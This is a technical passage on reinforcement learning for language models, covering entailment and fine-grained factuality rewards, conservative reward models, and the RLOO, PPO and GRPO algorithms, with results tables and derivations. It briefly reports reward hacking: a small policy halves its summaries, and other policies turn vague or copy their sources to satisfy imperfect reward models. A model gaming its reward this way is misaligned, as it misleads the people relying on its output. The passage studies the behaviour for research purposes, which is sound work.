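| Model | α | Sampling temperature | Entailed, by the classifier | ROUGE-1 | Attributed, by human raters | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | – | – | 63.9% | 45.3 | 27.3% | 21.7 |
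| Supervised on filtered data | – | – | 74.5% | 43.8 | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| RL, stronger KL penalty | 0.2 | 0.3 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| RL, weaker KL penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 56.6% | 17.7 |

The filtered model uses the classifier without reinforcement learning. The researchers discarded the 40% of training examples that the classifier rejected and ran ordinary supervised training on the rest. Human-rated attribution rose by only four points, compared with 29 for the better RL model. The paper gives a margin of about five or six points for each human figure. The margin is calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it is hardly large enough to explain a doubling.

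The scores in the classifier's column are weaker evidence of improvement, since the same classifier supplied the reward. A separate measure, Q², generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. It rose from 41.1 for the supervised model to 48.4 and 54.8 for the two RL models, so they also improved on a measure that training did not optimise.

### How much the KL penalty held back

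Attribution rises from 39.0% to 56.6% between the last two rows of the table, but both $\alpha$ and the sampling temperature change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Temperature controls how strongly generation favours the most likely tokens. The program raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so at $T=0.3$ probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.99 and 0.01. At a low temperature, the policy rarely samples unusual wording during training, so the reward can rarely reinforce a better wording.

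Roit and colleagues also varied the temperature and the KL penalty separately. At a given temperature, a weaker KL penalty led to more entailment, lower ROUGE and shorter summaries. At a given $\alpha$, a higher temperature also led to more entailment and lower ROUGE. The two main models differed in both settings, and both changes pushed in the same direction, so the 11.5-point gap in entailment reflects both changes. The separate comparison does show that a stronger KL penalty left more hallucination in the summaries on this dataset.

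This happened because the penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, which served as the reference policy. Human raters found that model about as unreliable as the BBC sentences it had learned from (27.3% and 23.6%). As the formula for the optimal policy implies, staying close to such a model means keeping many of its unsupported details. All the RL runs started from the model trained on unfiltered data, so the experiment does not show whether a strong penalty would have been less harmful with a cleaner reference policy.

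ROUGE is misleading here for the same reason. It compares each summary with the BBC's sentence, so deleting an unsupported name can lower the score. The model with the lowest ROUGE-1 was also rated best at capturing the article's main idea (78.0% of ratings, compared with 61.6% for the supervised model) and at being concise (61.0%, compared with 35.0%).

On Reddit summaries, where the starting model was already fairly faithful, the conflict nearly disappeared. Of the supervised model's summaries, 94.1% were entailed. Training with the same $\alpha$ of 0.1 raised this to 99.4% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.2 points, compared with 3.6 on XSum. The preference-trained model from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* scored 94.6% on the same test, with summaries about ten tokens longer. It had a different starting model, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a general preference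 reward improved faithfulness.

### Errors the classifier missed, and facts the policy dropped

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the best model's summaries, while human raters accepted 56.6%. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 of 100 summaries that a majority of raters had rejected. In 28 of them the fault was local, usually a name, number, place or job title that did not appear in the article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article mentioned him without a title. Roit and colleagues take the title to be correct, which makes this an extrinsic hallucination that happens to be true. The classifier had passed most of these errors, and they suggest that it relied on knowledge from its own training rather than only on the article. Further training against such a classifier cannot remove errors it does not detect, and a weaker KL penalty would not help either.

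The reward also doesn't penalize summaries for saying too little. Any summary that the article certainly entails receives the maximum reward of zero, so "Officials have made a statement" could score as well as a full account of what they announced. Only the KL penalty and the policy's starting point made the policy less likely to write such sentences.

To find out how the policy removed errors, the researchers tracked individual summaries through training in the run with the stronger penalty. They inspected 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between two checkpoints, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases, the policy left something out. For example, a summary about a child's death at a water park first reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter", and later just two arrests. In 13 cases, the policy replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as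 changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. It changed the claim itself in 16 cases and swapped one person or thing for another in eight. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

Leaving out a detail is often the right correction when the article does not support it. But the human evaluation had no question that penalized a policy for dropping a true secondary fact. The instructions defined a concise summary as one with only necessary details, so dropping such a fact could even raise the score. The higher ratings therefore show that the summaries kept the main idea, but not how much other supported information they left out.

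Roit and colleagues ran the setting with the stronger penalty on models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Entailment rose in all three. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest cut its summaries to about half the length of the BBC's sentences, a clear case of reward hacking that the KL penalty did not prevent. One possible reason is that the reference policy was always the same size as the policy. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference policy assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which increases the penalty for producing them. They also suggest that larger policies generalise better and can satisfy both parts of the objective. They did not test a small policy with a large reference policy, which could have separated these explanations.

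### Separate rewards for relevance and truth

An entailment reward does not measure topic drift or completeness, and it gives the whole text a single score. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) split the reward by type of error and by place in the text. In their main task, the model answered ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The policy was T5-large, first trained with SFT on 1,000 human-written answers.

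Annotators marked three kinds of fault in the SFT model's answers to about 2,850 other questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the passages contradicted or did not support; and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers for an ordinary preference dataset. Annotators checked a span of text for factual errors only if it was relevant. Of the spans they marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so by this count those faults were more common than factual errors.

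Three reward models learned from these labels. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) as +1 or −1, the factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gives a score to the whole answer. PPO receives each score at the last token of the segment that it judges:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\;\sum_{j\,:\,T_j^k=t} w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

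where $T_j^k$ is the position at which segment $j$ ends for reward model $k$. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, with $\beta=0.3$.

In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The answer begins with the false claim that it takes longer, then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, for a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for being correct and 0.3 because the answer is complete, for a total of 1.1. A preference reward model would give the tokens in both sentences a single shared score. With separate scores, the penalty for the false sentence doesn't affect the tokens of the true one after it, because rewards count only towards the tokens that come before them. With the $\lambda$ of 0.95 that Wu and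 colleagues chose for these runs, an unexpected penalty counts for about 36% of its size at a token 20 positions earlier.

The weights also determine when writing a doubtful sentence raises the expected reward. Suppose the sentence is relevant, has no commas, and has probability $p$ of passing the factuality check. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the completeness score, it adds $0.3+0.5p-0.5(1-p)=p-0.2$ to the reward on average. Omitting it adds nothing, so writing it gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of passing exceeds 20%. A reward that penalises falsehood can therefore still encourage guessing if its other terms reward relevant text.

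For comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran PPO with an ordinary preference reward from the same annotators. These are the automatic scores on 948 test questions, from the same reward models that training used:

| Model | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
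| Separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

A human evaluation of 200 questions gave broadly the same results. Both kinds of RL reduced factual errors, and the separate rewards reduced them more. The preference reward increased irrelevance and repetition compared with SFT. The separate rewards reduced them slightly at best, although relevance had its own reward model. Annotators judged the answer from separate rewards better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest.

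The preference runs used a weaker KL penalty ($\beta=0.2$), chosen by a search over settings for each method, and this may explain some of their extra topic drift. Their reward model also picked the annotators' preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Annotators agreed more when marking specific errors than when comparing whole answers, which probably made the separate reward models easier to train.

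### Training with one reward missing

The most useful result for telling the reward and the KL penalty apart is an ablation, in which Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time. The KL penalty still tied every RL run to the SFT model. These scores come from the 500 development questions:

| Training | Without relevance error | Without factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
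|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell almost ten points below the SFT model's. Without the relevance reward, the share of sub-sentences that passed the relevance check fell by half, and the answers became long collections of text copied from the passages. The KL penalty thus failed to preserve the reference policy's accuracy and relevance once the remaining rewards favoured something else. A much larger $\beta$ would have preserved them, but it would also have blocked the improvements in the second row. The scores come from imperfect models (the relevance model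 was 69.6% accurate on single sub-sentences and the factuality model 77.8% accurate on sentences), but the differences are large, and Wu and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they read the answers.

In one of their examples, the question is how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passage puts the total cost of the disaster at about $2 billion, including compensation for victims, towing and scrapping. The policy with all three rewards gave some unrequested background and then repeated this. The policy without the factuality reward gave a shorter answer that was closer to the question, but it falsely stated that raising the ship alone had cost about $2 billion.

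The conflict between relevance and factual accuracy was milder when all the rewards were used. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other weights fixed, the share of sub-sentences without a relevance error rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, but the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. Average length fell from 110 to 75. The relevance reward favours direct answers, which contained more than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked, because there the model had to choose the right name or date itself. Background copied from a passage is less likely to be false but more likely to be irrelevant.

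A change meant to reduce topic drift can therefore increase hallucination, at least on a task where the model may copy its source. Many of the factuality model's mistakes were on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it, which could also push a policy toward copying. As with Ziegler's early summaries, part of the accuracy gained from the factuality reward may therefore reflect safer text rather than a better understanding of the question.

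Wu and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for these question-answering runs, but they described the effect of changing the coefficient only for a separate experiment on toxic language. In that experiment, GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automatic toxicity detector provided the reward. Higher values of $\beta$ gave more fluent text, as measured by another language model, but also more toxic text, because they kept the trained model closer to the original GPT-2, which was fluent but tended to be toxic. Although this experiment concerned toxicity rather than hallucination, the pattern matches the one on XSum, where keeping the model closer to the supervised model preserved both its phrasing and its unsupported details.

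### Reward models and unfamiliar facts

A factuality model that has the relevant passages in its input only needs to compare texts. Without the passages, it must rely on what it learned in pretraining, and it can be wrong about the same things as the policy. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models answer questions beyond their knowledge with a kind of blind guess, the response that would have done best, on average, across the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by asking the pretrained model 12 times and counting the wrong answers.

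In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which response is best when a model doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and added a fifth option for abstaining. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random choice among the four answers averaged $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ points. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the policy guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it instead abstained more often as familiarity fell. Short trivia questions gave the same pattern. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when the chance $p$ of being right exceeds 60%, because $2p-3(1-p)$ is positive only above that point.

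The MMLU runs had a KL coefficient of zero, so the KL penalty cannot have produced the abstentions. PPO's clip was still active, with a very narrow range of 0.005, but it limits how fast the policy changes and does not favor abstaining. The starting policy did make abstention easier to learn. PPO can only reinforce abstentions that the policy produces, and SFT had already trained the policy to choose the abstention option half of the time.

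Reward models also make blind guesses about unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict whether an answer was correct. When the unfamiliar examples in the training data were all correct answers, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true, and when those examples were all false, it gave low scores. Kang and colleagues argued that scores that are too high do more harm. The policy may leave out a true statement if the reward model undervalues it, but it learns to produce more false statements if the reward model overvalues them.

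Suppose a policy adds obscure details to biographies, and 30% of them are true. If each true detail earns 2 points and each false one −3, the average reward per detail is −1.5, so the policy should stop adding them. But if the reward model accepts 80% of them as true, the average reward becomes +1.0, and training would make them more common. A KL penalty slows that increase but does not change the sign of the reward.

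The paper's remedy is a conservative reward model, trained on answers from the same pretrained model it is built on. The two share the same gaps in knowledge, so when a question is unfamiliar to the reward model, the sampled answer is mostly false and gets a low label. The reward model therefore learns to give low scores to unfamiliar material. The standard reward model used for comparison was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that could often give correct details that Llama 2 7B could not verify. The labels came from FActScore, an automatic tool that breaks a text into single facts and checks each one using retrieved documents. Both reward models were trained on 10,000 labelled examples.

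PPO then trained policies to write short biographies and to describe the plots of films and books. The starting point, the prompts and the KL coefficient of 0.5 were identical for both reward models. FActScore judged the following shares of facts to be true:

| Task | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

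Both PPO policies were trained with the same KL penalty, so the difference between them must come from the reward model. They produced about the same number of true facts, but the policy trained with the conservative reward model produced fewer false ones. Pessimism may not fully explain this, because the two reward models also had different training data. The conservative one had trained on text much like the text it would later score, while the standard one had trained on another model's writing, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this difference from that of pessimism.

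An example shows how the policy handled gaps in its knowledge. When asked about "Sam and Friends", an early American puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets. "Short films" is wrong, but this answer leaves out the invented dog and boy.

FActScore was used both to label the training data and to evaluate the results, so a model could learn from its consistent mistakes and would then appear to have improved. Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to run on every completion during PPO, so they trained a reward model to approximate it. Later work on factuality rewards for long answers added retrieval to the training loop.

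## The return to REINFORCE and the rise of RLOO, 2024

Nearly all experiments on human preferences and factuality up to early 2024 used PPO or a similar actor-critic method. PPO keeps a critic in memory alongside the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, and it has a reputation for being hard to tune. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for training language models. The team, mainly from the AI company Cohere, went back to REINFORCE and combined it with a baseline from a 2019 workshop paper. The resulting method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several completions for each prompt and uses their rewards as baselines for one another.

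### A completion as a single action

PPO's critic and clipping come from simulated robotics, where a policy starts from random behaviour and one noisy update can ruin it. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a language model after pretraining and SFT is a much safer starting point. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they found that after SFT, from the second token on, about 60% of the next-token probability went to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Earlier failures of REINFORCE on text, such as the one Ranzato and colleagues reported, came from untrained or weak starting models.

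These measurements do not prove that the gradient has low variance. If each of 60 tokens has a probability of 60%, the whole completion has a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion, so completions still vary enormously. But unlike in Ranzato's experiments, nearly all of them are now readable text that a reward can usefully rank.

Ahmadian and colleagues also argue against using a critic. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, whereas a robot's action can have uncertain effects. The reward model also scores only the finished completion. They therefore treat the completion as one action with one reward, and make no predictions for partial texts.

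Treating the whole response as a single action loses less information about individual tokens than one might expect. In the earlier three-token example, the total reward from each token to the end was 0.74, 0.79 and 0.78 under PPO, while the single-action version gives all three tokens 0.74. The numbers differ only because PPO leaves the KL penalties of earlier tokens out of each token's total. If the text were also scored partway through, the loss could be much larger.

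### Removing PPO's parts

To test the argument, the researchers examined PPO's components on the Llama model, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which records human preferences between chatbot replies. They started with $\lambda$, the setting in generalised advantage estimation that trades noise against bias from the critic. Reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ across the values 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Only $\lambda=1$ is free of the critic's bias, so the bias reduced reward more than the extra noise did.

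Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch on average, across all the models and datasets tested. Turning it off, and then removing the probability ratio as well, slightly improved the reward. But the training program took only two gradient steps per batch. At the first step every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping could act only on the second. The result supports dropping the clip in recipes that take only a few gradient steps per batch, but provides little evidence about recipes that make many passes over old data.

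With $\lambda=1$ and no clip or ratio, what remains is REINFORCE applied token by token with a critic as its baseline. The paper calls this vanilla policy gradient. Its final comparison was with REINFORCE on whole completions, using the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. The simpler method did about as well or slightly better, so the critic's predictions for partial texts did not earn their cost. (The two methods differ both in their treatment of tokens and in their baselines, so the experiment can't say which difference mattered.)

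### The leave-one-out baseline

An average over the whole of training is a crude baseline because prompts differ in difficulty. If the average is 0.5 and every completion for an easy prompt scores about 0.9, REINFORCE makes all of them more probable, including the worst. It would be better to compare each completion with others for the same prompt.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, did this for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their network generated a tour as a sequence of cities, much as a language model generates a sequence of tokens. They sampled several tours for the same map, used the others as the baseline for each one, and needed less data to reach the same performance. *ARMS* (2021) also credits the estimator to a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles.

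For a prompt $x$ with $k$ independent completions $y_1,\dots,y_k$ and shaped rewards $R_i=R(x,y_i)$, the RLOO gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The bracket is the advantage of completion $i$: its own reward minus the average reward of the others. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof that the estimate is unbiased. For $j\neq i$ the two completions are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages:

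$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_j\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\cdot 0=0$$

The second factor is zero, as in the earlier proof for baselines, so every baseline term averages to zero. This leaves the mean of $k$ ordinary REINFORCE estimates, each of which equals the true gradient on average.

In the earlier example with two possible completions, the policy has probability 0.8 of producing the completion that scores 10 and 0.2 of producing the one that scores 11, and the true gradient is 0.16. With RLOO and $k=2$, both samples are the same 68% of the time, so the advantages and the estimate are zero. In the other 32% of cases, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the estimate is $\tfrac12(1\times0.8+1\times0.2)=0.5$. The average estimate is $0.32\times0.5=0.16$, which equals the true gradient. The standard deviation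 is 0.23, compared with 3.05 for two samples without a baseline and 0.17 for two samples with the true mean reward as the baseline, so RLOO achieves most of the reduction without requiring the true mean.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.17 comes from estimating the baseline from so few samples. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k-1$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/(k-1)$, and the advantage has variance $\sigma^2k/(k-1)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ at $k=2$ and $4\sigma^2/3$ at $k=4$. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) addresses this weakness of per-prompt baselines with "shrinkage" baselines, named after a statistical technique that makes noisy averages more stable by pulling them towards a common value.

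There is an equivalent form that is easier to program. Let $\bar R$ be the mean of all $k$ rewards, including the completion's own. Then

$$R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big)$$

The program can compute one mean reward per prompt, subtract it from each of that prompt's rewards and multiply the result by $k/(k-1)$. Without that factor, the average gradient would point in the right direction but be too small by a fixed proportion (a quarter at $k=4$).

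The proof relies on independent samples, but sampling independently from a confident policy can waste effort on duplicates. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) derives an unbiased estimator that avoids duplicates, but the method is more complicated because the samples are no longer independent. RLOO for language models uses the simpler version, with independent samples.

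### The KL penalty inside a group

Since RLOO works with shaped rewards, the KL penalty enters the comparison between completions. Suppose that four completions for one prompt, A to D, get scores of 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, that their log-probability ratios of policy to reference policy are 3, 1, 6 and 0, and that $\beta=0.1$. The shaped rewards are then 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. For A, the baseline is the average of the other three, 0.23, and the advantage is 0.47. The whole group looks like this:

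| Completion | Score | Log ratio | Shaped reward | Part of advantage from scores | Part from KL penalty | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 | +0.53 | −0.07 | +0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 | +0.27 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.53 | +0.33 | −0.20 |

C has the second-best score, and without the penalty its advantage would be +0.27. But the policy is about 400 times as likely as the reference policy to write C, so the penalty makes its advantage negative. The sign changes when $\beta$ passes 0.057. The update then makes C less probable, with the same weight as D, the completion with the lowest score. The penalty has this effect whether C is a confident invention or a correct answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

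The penalty changes the advantages only when log ratios differ within the group. Completion A has a log ratio of 3, but the penalty lowers its advantage by just 0.07 because the other completions' log ratios average 2.3. If all four completions had the same log ratio, however large, the penalty would cancel out of every advantage.

Equal scores cancel in the same way. If a policy answers the Ebola question with the false "2021" 99% of the time and the correct "2019" otherwise, about 96% of groups of four contain only the false year. A reward for correctness gives all four completions in such a group a score of 0, so the scores produce no update. If the completions differ in wording, only the KL penalty remains in the advantages, and it pushes the policy back towards the wording that the reference policy prefers. The policy can learn the right year only from the other 4% of groups. The estimate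 is still unbiased, but when correct answers are rare, nearly all of the information comes from the few groups that happen to contain one.

### The win rates

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and HH dialogues. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, for both datasets, and Llama for HH only. Within each setting, all the online methods used the same reward model. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.10 for HH. GPT-4 then judged completions for held-out prompts against the reference summary for TL;DR and the human annotator's preferred reply for HH.

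Besides PPO and REINFORCE, the comparison included DPO and RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning). RAFT samples $k$ completions, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the policy to imitate it. The figures are win rates in percent, with the average length of the Llama models' replies in tokens:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length, HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
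| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points in the three settings. It had the advantage of more completions per prompt, but REINFORCE with a single sample also beat PPO in all three. Going from two samples to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3 to 61.9, and lowered its win rate on HH with Pythia.

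The 32-point gap on Llama is somewhat suspect. Twenty of those points separate PPO from vanilla policy gradient, which also has a critic. Removing the clip had made little difference on the same model and dataset, so the likely causes are the value of $\lambda$, which any user of PPO can set to 1, and a PPO run that went badly. The PPO policy's replies averaged 16.5 tokens. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it replied only "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury", while the RLOO policies added an explanation and some advice. The tuning was also slightly uneven, because the researchers tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient.

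On Llama, PPO, vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE and the two RLOO policies rank in the same order by win rate as by reply length. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and a 16-token reply will often lose that comparison even if everything in it is true. DPO's much longer replies did not win more often, so length does not fully explain the win rates. Still, its influence makes win rate a poor guide to hallucination, because a longer reply has more room for false statements.

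Neither of the instructions to GPT-4 mentioned truth. It had to judge whether summaries covered the most important points precisely and concisely. One sample post describes caffeine gummies with 90 mg of caffeine per serving, at about $9 a bottle. The summary from RLOO with four samples gives the price per bottle and says the product "contains 90 mg of caffeine", which reads as the amount in the whole bottle. PPO's summary omits the caffeine content and correctly reports a cost of around $20 a month. One example isn't enough to rank the methods, but a judge looking for important points could easily prefer the RLOO summary despite its misleading caffeine figure.

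Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments or study over-optimisation of the reward model. Over-optimisation matters here because they evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run, which may come later in training than the best one, as it did in Gao's experiments.

### A well-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, attributed PPO's poor results in academic comparisons to the way people ran it. They started from a baseline PPO with a batch size of 64 and first added advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to a standard size. They then made the batch much larger, and finally updated the reference policy slowly during training, using a moving average of the trained policy's parameters.

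They tested these versions on HH with Llama 2 7B and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with CodeLlama 34B. The APPS figures are the percentage of problems solved with five attempts. The HH dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training.

| Version | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | HH, dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
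| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + large batch | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

On code, the baseline PPO did less than half as well as the model it started from, while the tuned version clearly outperformed that model. A comparison with the untuned version would have made PPO look useless. On dialogue, tuning made little difference because the baseline already achieved most of the improvement.

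The moving reference policy also makes the KL penalty less effective at keeping the policy close to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues explain that a fixed reference policy can keep it too close on hard tasks. With a moving one, the policy can end up any distance from the SFT model as long as it changes gradually, so the penalty no longer protects whatever accuracy that model had. This is a good trade on programming problems with tests, but it could be a bad one on open questions with an unreliable reward, which these experiments did not examine.

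Xu and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or RLOO, but both papers tested DPO on HH, which allows a rough comparison. Both used GPT-4 as the judge. Against the annotators' preferred replies, Ahmadian's Llama models won 61.9% of the time with DPO and 32.0% with PPO. In Xu's tests, DPO won 55%, tied 21% and lost 24%, while PPO won 57%, tied 21% and lost 22%. When Xu compared the two directly, PPO beat DPO 42% to 30%, with the rest tied. The base models and the treatment of ties differ, but PPO's 30-point deficit in one paper and slight lead in the other suggest that Ahmadian's PPO baseline on Llama was weak. RLOO beat DPO by only 2.2 points in Ahmadian's Llama tests, so a well-tuned PPO might have come close to RLOO.

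Even so, if PPO needs the right $\lambda$, batch size and normalisation to match RLOO, RLOO is the safer choice for a team without the time to find them. Two years later, Zeng and colleagues repeat the argument that gradients in language-model training are not noisy enough to justify PPO's safeguards, but they note that developers still use both. Their experiments compare other methods, so they add no new evidence on whether PPO or RLOO works better.

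### Sensitivity to the KL coefficient

*Back to Basics* also tests the KL penalty, though only for RLOO and RAFT. The researchers trained Pythia on HH with two completions per prompt and different values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies ended at the same divergence from the reference policy, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference policy.

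The reason is that RAFT uses the shaped reward only to choose a winner, which it then imitates at full strength. In the group of four above, RAFT would train on A, although the policy is already 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write it. The penalty can change which completion wins, but it cannot weaken the imitation or push the policy away from all four. RLOO multiplies each completion's gradient by its advantage, so a larger penalty can change both the size and the sign of the update.

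With $k=2$ the contrast is easy to write down. If $y_+$ has the higher shaped reward and $y_-$ the lower, the RLOO loss is

$$\frac{R_+-R_-}{2}\,\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)+\ln\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big]$$

with the rewards treated as fixed numbers. It raises one completion and lowers the other, in proportion to the gap between them. RAFT's loss is just $-\ln\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)$, which is the same for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 10.

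The same property explains the results of a test with noisy rewards. The researchers added random noise to the reward model's output, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Both methods lost reward, but RAFT lost far more at the two higher levels, because noise that reverses a ranking makes it imitate the wrong completion. Unlike random noise, a reward model's consistent overrating of confident falsehoods recurs in every group, so averaging over completions does not remove it. The experiments with $\beta$ and with noise measured only reward and divergence, so they do not show how either affects false answers.

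### GRPO's version of the baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) became known as the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason about mathematics and code. Like RLOO it has no critic and samples a group of completions for each prompt. As Zeng and colleagues write it, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Apart from that division, this is RLOO's advantage without the factor $k/(k-1)$. GRPO also keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip for each token, and subtracts its KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the advantages contain only the scores.

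For the four completions above, the scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.316. GRPO's advantages are +1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26, while RLOO without the penalty gives +0.53, −0.27, +0.27 and −0.53. The ratio of GRPO's advantage to RLOO's is the same for all four completions. In this group, C keeps its positive advantage, and the KL penalty has to oppose it through a separate part of the gradient.

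Within one group, the two methods' advantages differ only in scale, but that scale affects how much each prompt contributes to training. RLOO's factor of $k/(k-1)$ is the same for every prompt, so a change in the learning rate can absorb it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt. If one completion scores 0.51 and three score 0.50, GRPO gives them the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO's advantages would be a hundred times smaller for the first set than for the second. Under GRPO, a reward model's slight and perhaps meaningless preference for a more confident wording can therefore produce a full-sized update.

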